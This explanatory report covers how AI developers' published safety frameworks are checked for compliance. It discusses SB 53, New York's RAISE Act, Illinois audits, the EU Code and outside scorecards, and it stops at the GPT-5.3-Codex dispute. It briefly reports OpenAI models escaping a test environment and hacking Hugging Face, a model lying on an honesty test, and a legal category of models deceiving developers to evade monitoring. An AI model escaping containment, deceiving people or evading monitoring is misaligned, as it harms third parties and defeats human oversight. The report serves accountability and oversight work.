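# Auditing AI developers against their published safety frameworks, and how rule-checking affects what they report

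## What a safety framework is and what it means to check one

A safety framework is a document in which a developer, a company that trains frontier AI models, states how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable systems. These risks include help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI have published their own under similar names. Developers began writing these documents voluntarily, but regulators, auditors and watchdog groups now treat them as rules and try to determine whether developers follow them.

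### The parts of a framework

Developers' frameworks have much the same parts. A capability threshold describes something a model might become able to do that would make severe harm more likely. For instance, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI systems that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. Safeguards are the protections the developer must then provide: security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run the model) and limits on use, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Governance provisions set out who makes decisions, who is told about problems and who checks compliance.

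METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows how much the twelve frameworks have in common. All twelve contain deployment safeguards and some provision for accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight name conditions under which the developer would halt development. Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks also cover more ordinary harms, such as unlawful discrimination.

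Frameworks link thresholds to safeguards through if-then commitments: if a model has a certain capability, the developer will have a certain protection in place before going further. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, credits Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, with describing the frameworks in these terms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of the three areas of capability it covers. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before deployment. A model reaches "Critical" when it introduces a new kind of threat without ready precedent. METR quotes the framework as saying that "Critical capabilities require safeguards even during the development of the covered system."

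A safety framework is attractive because a developer can commit in advance to how it will respond if dangerous capabilities arrive, without anyone having to agree now on when that will happen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what a complete framework would need. The developer first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then picks a measurable sign of danger and a measurable sign that the safeguards work, and sets a level for each. If the danger level is reached, the developer must meet the safeguard level or pause.

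Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, came fairly close to this in its rules on deployment. Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after implementing the corresponding safeguards and running a follow-up assessment. Anthropic has since replaced that version with one that makes fewer unconditional promises.

Much of a framework is not written in if-then form. Zhu counts any statement that binds the developer to a practice as a commitment, at any strength from "must" to "may". Anthropic's current policy also provides for a public roadmap of safety goals, which the company describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anyone checking a framework therefore first has to sort its statements by how strongly they bind the developer.

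### From voluntary policy to rule

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version in December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Twelve developers had published frameworks by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed twelve that December, along with six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. SB 53, a California law, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The European Union has added its own duties through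 a code of practice, and New York and Illinois have also passed laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

As a side effect, a developer may now have more than one document that could be called its safety framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the new legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework stayed in place as the foundation. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Developers also revise these documents. Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions by July 2026, so a claim that the company broke its own rule means little unless we know which document and version applied at the time.

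### Compliance, adequacy and danger

Checking a developer can mean asking any of three questions. A compliance audit is an independent check of whether the developer does what its framework says. An adequacy review judges whether the framework would keep risk acceptably low if the developer followed it faithfully. A model evaluation tests whether a particular model is dangerous. All three questions have come up about Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026.

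On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, if suitably equipped, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even where defences are strong and without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first model to meet the commitment's condition at the Critical level. OpenAI responded by making the model harder to use for harmful cyber requests and undertaking to monitor its activity, even though this would sometimes slow or stop legitimate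 work, as its officials told reporters in Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.

None of this shows whether OpenAI followed its rules. The Critical level calls for safeguards during development, so a compliance auditor would want to know what protections Astra had in early August and how quickly they changed after the results came in. Other commitments concern publication. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for loss of control. An auditor could check whether the allegation is true by comparing what OpenAI promised with what it published, but not by testing Astra's hacking ability.

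An adequacy review would assess how much risk would remain if OpenAI had done everything the framework required. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August. By then it had also introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI says Astra had no part in the attack, but Astra came under the same framework. Since OpenAI was rewriting its rules after the attack, it presumably had doubts about the old ones, whether or not it had followed them.

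A developer can break its framework's rules without adding much risk, or follow them when the rules themselves are inadequate. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and listed where it had fallen short. The list is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). In one small breach, it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal and argued that the extra days had produced better tests. It then extended the interval to six months. The same conduct would pass a compliance audit under the new rule, but the audit would not assess whether six months is a sensible interval for models that improve this quickly.

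Another item on the list, that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation, deserves more attention than the missed deadline. Elicitation means using techniques that bring out the most a model can do, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic believed that the risk of substantially underestimating the model's abilities was low. Still, a model may look harmless only because the test was weak, in which case the compliance shortfall also makes the evaluation less reliable.

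A developer can also comply fully with a poor rule. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks contain almost no commitment to look for risks outside the familiar categories. A developer could run every biological and cyber test it had promised, on time, and miss a danger of another kind. Under its current policy, Anthropic will commission an outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" about once a year. Separately, it is working towards having outside experts comment on its Risk Reports, in which it assesses the danger from its models. Those experts may dispute its reasoning and its view of the overall risk. A clean result from the procedural review would suggest that Anthropic is reliable, but it would be weak evidence about whether its models are safe.

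In practice, compliance and adequacy are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To decide whether OpenAI has kept that promise, an auditor has to decide how much is sufficient, which is most of the question in an adequacy review. By contrast, checking a three-month deadline only requires comparing dates. Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether developers have kept them. An awkward consequence is that developers who write more exact rules are easier to catch breaking them.

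### Who can see, and who wants to know

Even an exact rule is hard to check from outside. If a developer promises to complete certain tests before release, an outsider sees only the release date and whatever the developer publishes about the tests. The outsider does not see whether the tests ran on the final version of the model, whether somebody cut them short, who signed off on the results, or whether any promised monitoring was switched on. That evidence is in internal reports, computer logs and the memories of staff.

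Homewood and colleagues describe an information asymmetry between the people who implement a framework and almost everyone else. Even within the company, senior managers, directors and employees on unrelated projects may know little more than the public about whether a particular safeguard works as described. Anthropic's policy addresses this by letting staff report suspected noncompliance anonymously, giving the board quarterly updates on those reports, and sharing unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees.

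Outside the company, regulators need the information because they cannot enforce a duty without seeing whether the developer has met it. Customers who build products on a model take on some of its risks but can see little of how the developer manages them. Competitors also have an interest because, as Homewood and colleagues note, some developers define acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have already deployed. Anthropic has adopted commitments that apply only where it can be confident about what its competitors are doing, and it concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell. A credible audit of one developer could therefore change what another is obliged to do.

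### What checking might do to the developer

The case for compliance audits is that they should make developers keep more of their promises and give outsiders more reason to believe those promises. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees improved their performance when they expected an audit. They add that an outside reviewer can notice lapses the company has overlooked, or hear from staff about problems that never reached senior management. Most of this evidence comes from older and better-understood fields than frontier AI, so the size of the effect on AI developers is unknown, but the direction seems plausible. Without audits, outsiders can't distinguish a developer that makes real sacrifices to honour its framework from one that ignores it. Verification lets the honest developer get some credit. It may also ease the pressure to rush out untested models, since each company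 would have better grounds for believing that its rivals were taking precautions too.

The worry on the other side is that if-then commitments can discourage thorough testing, because the "if" is usually the developer's own finding. If a company tests hard and discovers a dangerous capability, it must pay for safeguards and perhaps delay a release. With lighter testing, it might find nothing and remain in compliance without doing either. A promise to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing guards against this, but METR found one in only seven of the twelve frameworks.

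What a developer discovers about its models can expose it to lawsuits as well as delays. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly" and chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. So the case, as reported, depends heavily on what the company knew, though the state could fairly reply that it objects to the testing and not the knowledge. A developer that fears such a suit has good reason to repair its test environment, but also a reason to be careful about what its staff write down. Homewood and colleagues count self-censorship by employees and damage to reputation among the drawbacks of compliance reviews, though they expect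 that methods from other industries can limit them.

Both effects could occur in the same company at once. Staff might complete every sign-off that an auditor will look for but skip an extra test that no rule required, even though it might have revealed an expensive problem. Which effect is stronger depends a good deal on the consequences of disclosure. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its three-day delay in 2024, when no statute penalized it for breaching its own policy.

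## How law turns a published framework into a binding rule

When Anthropic disclosed its missed deadline in 2024, its framework was a voluntary policy. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that let the state penalise a large developer for breaching its own framework. The laws let each developer decide most of its framework's content, including which tests to promise and which results would count as dangerous.

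*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the thinking behind California's SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they have most of the technical expertise, and government bodies then verify the companies' claims. The law is much more specific about what developers must disclose than about how anyone will verify it.

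METR compared the main regimes in July 2026. The state laws closely resemble one another, except that Illinois requires audits. The European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice, which explains how to comply with the Act, go further than the state laws in addressing whether a developer's precautions are good enough.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
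|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds as California | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, though the AI Office can add or exempt models |
| What developers must publish | Framework, reasons for material changes, and a report with each new model | Similar, with a more detailed framework | As in California, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | Under the Code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to assess or reduce risk; fuller versions go to the AI Office |
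| Who checks | No routine audit; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | An independent auditor, every year | The AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
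| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

### Publishing a framework and complying with it

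California's SB 53, as enacted and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of model weights and the risks of internal model use. With each new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow the framework.

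SB 53 requires developers to "comply with" their own frameworks, which turns their promises into legal duties. If a developer's framework promises to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, skipping that test violates state law, even though SB 53 does not itself prescribe the test. Another developer that never promised the test could lawfully omit it.

Before passing SB 53, legislators added an express duty for developers to comply with their own published rules and removed a requirement to describe those rules "in specific detail". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), contains the earlier draft. That draft required developers to write, implement and publish their rules, but did not expressly require them to comply. The detail it required included what developers would do on reaching each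 threshold. The enacted law binds developers more clearly to what they write, but gives them more freedom to write it vaguely. A promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards would probably satisfy the duty to publish, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a developer had broken it.

New York has a better chance of correcting this. Its legislators substantially rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, bringing it closer to California's SB 53 and delaying enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended act still requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a section on rulemaking authority. A regulator with that authority can spell out what a general duty means. In California, SB 53 authorises the Office of Emergency Services to make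 regulations only about recognising equivalent federal rules.

### Changing the rules

A developer bound by its own framework can also change it. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a material modification must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's permission, even if the new version is weaker. Anthropic's extension of its testing interval would have required a public explanation if it counted as material. The law sets no standard for how good the explanation must be.

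Because of the 30-day period, a developer could relax a commitment, release a model the next day and publish the relaxed framework four weeks later. The statute does not settle whether the developer would have complied with "its" framework on the day of release, when the public could see only the old one. The transparency report offers some protection. It is due no later than the release and must summarise the steps the developer took to follow the framework, so a careful reader might notice that a promised step was missing.

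Illinois copied California's revision rule, but the EU Code requires more. A developer that signs the Code must keep a changelog recording how and why it updated its framework, and must give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming an update. The developer itself must also assess both the framework's adequacy and its own compliance at least every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that its compliance has slipped.

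### False statements about compliance

SB 53 separately bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. Before this law, a large developer that wrongly announced it had followed its safety policy risked mainly embarrassment, unless someone could bring a case under more general law. It now risks a civil penalty under SB 53 itself.

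There is an exception for a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. For example, a developer might announce that it finished every promised test before release, relying on a test log that later turns out to be wrong. The exception would probably apply if its staff had checked the log with ordinary care. It might not apply if they sincerely believed the log but had ignored obvious signs of error, because their belief would be honest but unreasonable.

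The good-faith exception covers only the statement. Failing to comply with the framework is a separate violation, and SB 53 provides no good-faith defence for it. In the example, the developer could avoid a penalty for the announcement but still face one for the missing test. Its good faith could presumably reduce that penalty, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

### What developers must report to the state

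The state laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define narrowly. One kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

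This list does not include breaches of the framework. A developer that skipped a promised evaluation and released a model without harming anyone would have broken California law, but would not have to report the breach as an incident. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would also have made a model's first crossing of a danger threshold reportable, whether or not any harm followed, but legislators had removed that trigger by September.

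The deadlines also start at different points. In California, the 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois, the period starts when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot wait for an internal investigation to remove all doubt. New York's regulator interprets the state's 72-hour deadline in much the same way, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

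An initial report to Illinois need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, so a regulator might learn little more from it than that safeguards failed. Under the EU Code, developers have longer to report in many cases but must explain more. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. If the problem continues, the signatory sends updates at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports must analyse the root cause and describe what the developer did to correct it, so a regulator could learn from them why safeguards failed.

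Large developers must also send each state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries could alert officials to a dangerous model before its release, but the states keep them confidential, so outside watchdogs will not see them.

### The audit that California dropped

California legislators considered compliance audits at least twice. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and then convened a group of experts, whose 2025 report recommended independent assessment. The July draft of SB 53 followed that recommendation by requiring annual audits from 2030.

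Under the dropped clause, the auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially complied with its own rules during the previous year. It would also have listed any place where those rules were not "stated clearly enough to determine whether the large developer has complied", so a promise too vague to break would have been reported as untestable. The audit team would have needed one person with expertise in corporate compliance and another with technical expertise in model safety. The auditor, rather than the developer, would have sent a summary to the attorney general.

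The committee chose 2030 because stakeholders warned that there were few qualified AI auditors and no settled standards for their work. Supporters hoped that a market for audits would develop if future demand was known. The committee also objected to letting developers assess themselves, comparing it to letting students grade their own exams.

By September, legislators had removed the audit clause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis that month that they had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and it listed the omission of the audits first. Legislators had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. The enacted law therefore requires developers to comply with their frameworks but doesn't provide for routine checks that they do. The attorney general can investigate, but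 would first need some reason to suspect a breach, perhaps from an employee, a watchdog group or an inconsistency in the published reports.

### The audit that Illinois requires

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A developer large enough to qualify must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and public statements. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

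Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor's central finding is whether the developer has "substantially complied". The act does not define the term, so auditors will have to decide how much weight to give each failure. Counting failures would be a poor guide if, for example, a developer met 95 of 100 commitments but the five it missed included all its biological weapons tests. The auditor must also describe any material deviations, explain them and recommend improvements, but a small lapse such as Anthropic's three-day delay might never appear in the report.

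Even after a favourable audit finding, Illinois could in principle penalise a developer for a breach that the auditor considered too minor to mention. The penalty section covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", without the qualifier "substantially". However, the severity of the breach limits the penalty, so such a case would probably not be worth bringing.

The auditor must also give a detailed assessment of internal controls, the routines a company uses to make sure its staff follow its rules. A control might be a required sign-off before release, with a record of who gave it. The act specifically requires the auditor to assess whether the developer has appointed senior people to implement its rules and given them real power to do so. This part of the audit may be more useful than the overall verdict because it can warn of a future failure. For example,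 a company could go through an uneventful year without a breach even though nobody in its safety team had the authority to stop a release.

To protect the auditor's independence, the act forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The report must name the people involved, disclose conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. Still, the developer can choose a different auditor the next year, so an auditor that wants repeat business has some reason to please the developer even though its fee can't depend on the results. The Illinois penalty section names only developers, whereas the California draft would have fined auditors up to $10,000 for violations.

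Auditors are entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may require them to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking or copying. These precautions are reasonable for documents about weapons or network security, but they could slow a large audit, and a developer might apply them more widely than necessary.

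The developer must post a summary and a redacted version of the report online within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If they request access, the act entitles them to a version that may still contain redactions. The developer must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so the evidence should still exist if the state later sues.

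METR describes the Illinois audit as procedural because the act never directs the auditor to judge whether a model is safe. The audit also excludes incident reporting, because it covers only one section of the act and the duty to report incidents is in another. An auditor could therefore find that a developer substantially complied even if it had concealed a reportable incident, unless the concealment also breached the developer's framework or involved a misleading public statement.

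### Penalties and who can seek them

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For any developer above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, that maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. New York and Illinois set the same limit for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for later ones. The statutes do not explain how to count violations, so if a developer omits one promised test from ten models, a court may have to decide whether it committed one violation or ten. For the most valuable products, a delay could easily cost more than the fine. Publicity and the risk of other lawsuits may therefore matter more to a developer than the penalty itself.

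In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The Midas Project can argue publicly that OpenAI broke its framework, but it cannot take that claim to court under SB 53. Enforcement therefore depends on whether each state's attorney general has the staff and interest to bring a case.

New York has begun to build that capacity. Its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A separate office, DIGIT, will register large developers and receive their reports. It will also review their frameworks with help from a new research centre at Binghamton University, which will independently evaluate advanced AI systems, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. These reviews may give New York some of the expert scrutiny that Illinois expects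 from auditors, although New York does not require an annual compliance audit.

### What the European AI Office can demand

The EU reaches a similar result by a different legal route. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, test their models, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Code of Practice sets out in detail how a developer can show that it has met these broader duties. Not every broken promise in a developer's framework violates the act.

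Developers must comply with the act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it has to show the AI Office that it complies by other adequate means. The Office can ask whether a signatory kept its promises to write a framework, implement it and submit a report before putting a model on the market. The European Commission said in its 2025 guidelines that developers outside the Code could expect more requests for information. Signing should therefore make compliance easier to demonstrate, though it also gives the regulator more precise promises to check.

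The AI Office can demand documents and other information from a developer. If these are not enough, it can require access to the model and evaluate it. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Refusing access or supplying misleading information can lead to a fine. None of the three state laws expressly gives an agency the power to test a model and order it off the market.

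The Office can also challenge a developer's judgement. Under the Code, a framework must explain how the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, and each model report must justify the conclusion that the remaining risk meets that standard. The Office could therefore still question the models of a developer that followed an inadequate framework perfectly. The Code also normally calls for independent outside evaluators, except for models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, ones already assessed. These evaluators test models, so their work does not replace a compliance audit.

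Developers have had to comply with these duties since August 2025, but the Office has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to develop a settled practice. How strict the regime proves will depend heavily on how often the Office investigates beyond the documents developers send it.

### Untrue safety promises as deception

Consumer-protection law, which is much older than these statutes, offers another way to enforce a framework. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal act, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The commission has used this principle for decades against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies. Many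 of those companies had no duty to make the promises, but once they did, they could not mislead customers about keeping them.

The same reasoning could apply to AI safety. If a developer's website promises outside testing before every release and the developer skips it, the regulator could argue that the developer gave customers a false account of the product. The promise could also appear in a press release instead of a framework, or come from a company too small for SB 53 to cover. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack shows that a state is willing to use general business law against a developer.

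In a deception case, a regulator might struggle to show that ordinary users chose a chatbot because of a commitment about weapons testing, though business customers may care more. A company can also avoid this liability by promising less, so deception law is a poor way to obtain commitments in the first place. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish something on each of its ten subjects. The new duties in California and Illinois add to those in other laws, so a developer that complies with the AI statute can still face a deception claim.

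### Other proposals and the White House accord

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI auditing. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm from their models. This is called a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes liability for those who meet set conditions. AB 1405 would have set up a state system for enrolling AI auditors, with rules on their conduct and a way to report misconduct. The Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis noted that AB 1405 had raised the same concern as SB 53, that the audit market was immature. METR's comparison of frontier AI laws a year later included neither bill.

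President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If the companies follow through, outside auditors could be working well before the Illinois deadline. But the accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Deception law might still apply if the company told customers that an external auditor had checked its safety practices when none had.

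A binding federal audit law would affect California and Illinois differently. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois would accept federal compliance in place of compliance with its whole act, but only if the federal rules also required independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. Those audits would have to cover incident reporting, which the Illinois audit does not. Congress could still override the state laws directly, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

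## Checking a developer from public documents

Journalists, researchers and watchdog groups already look for breaches using only what developers publish. The Midas Project, for example, runs a dashboard called Watchtower that records changes to the largest developers' safety policies and apparent violations of them.

### How an outsider checks a commitment

The checker starts with a commitment and works out what public evidence should exist if the developer kept it. The best evidence is usually a system card, also called a model card, in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The checker compares the card with the wording of the commitment, and the card's date with the model's release date. If something seems to be missing, the checker asks the developer, who may point to an exception or to a document the checker overlooked. The checker then publishes the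 finding with any reply.

Promises to publish are the easiest to check. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would continue to publish its findings with each frontier model release. An outsider can check this with a release date and a search of OpenAI's website. In the framework itself, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results for each category of capability and its reasons for deploying the model. If the model is above the High threshold, OpenAI must also describe the safeguards. However, these commitments cover only "major deployments", and OpenAI may summarise or redact what it publishes, so a report that says little about safeguards might still comply.

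xAI has provided some of the plainest examples. Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports for the Midas Project that xAI also published its full framework six months after the deadline it had accepted at the Seoul summit. Nobody needed inside information to discover either lapse.

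Numerical limits are almost as easy to check if the developer publishes the model's score. According to Gallagher, xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. The exact limit made the problem easy to spot, but it did not prevent a dispute over which models it covered.

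### Scoring what developers promise

Some outsiders grade developers' frameworks as a whole instead of pursuing individual breaches. In the most detailed example, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance.

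A developer receives a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. It gets 0% if its framework never mentions the practice, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% for substantial detail with only minor gaps. Firm promises score higher than statements that the company "may consider" doing something. One researcher gave the initial scores in three areas and another did so for governance, then two more reviewed all 780 scores. The researchers published their reasoning and the passages they relied on, so a developer that disagrees with a score can challenge the evidence behind it.

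Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a developer would score 54% if it adopted the best provision they found in any framework for each criterion. Most companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying their competitors.

| Area | Median score | Highest score | Score from combining the best provisions |
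|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Risk analysis was the weakest area even when the frameworks' best provisions were combined. No developer stated the maximum risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity. Among safeguards, measures against loss of control had a median score of only 6%, and developers tended to describe research they hoped to do. The frameworks also contained little to help anyone check compliance. Seven developers scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

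These scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard, which they call aspirational. Anthropic's score is for an old version of its policy, version 2.2. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

More fundamentally, the study's scores are based on what companies promise and don't show whether they keep those promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices but sparse documents may score too low, while a company that makes detailed promises and ignores them may score too high. The scores also measure whether a framework contains a process, not how good the process is. A developer could earn credit for defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an outside audit and then hiring an auditor without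 the necessary expertise.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reach a harsher conclusion about a single developer in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They use affordance analysis, which examines what a text demands of people and what it only encourages or allows. If their title is right, a checker who reads OpenAI's framework strictly may struggle to prove any failure to reduce risk. But the framework does use the word "require", and one such requirement led to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute described below.

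Other scorecards give more weight to what developers do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues say the index has 33 indicators in six domains, so frameworks are only part of it. Such broader assessments also count conduct like publishing model cards and safety research. A high grade is therefore weak evidence that a developer followed its framework, because the developer can earn credit for good research that the framework never promised.

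The choice of evidence can change the rankings. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta made more explicit commitments on threat scenarios and on monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch, another public scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also ranked Google DeepMind above Meta. All three rankings could be right, since a developer can do more safety work than a rival while promising less.

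### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required. SB 53 had been in force for about six weeks, so the case looked like a possible first test of the law.

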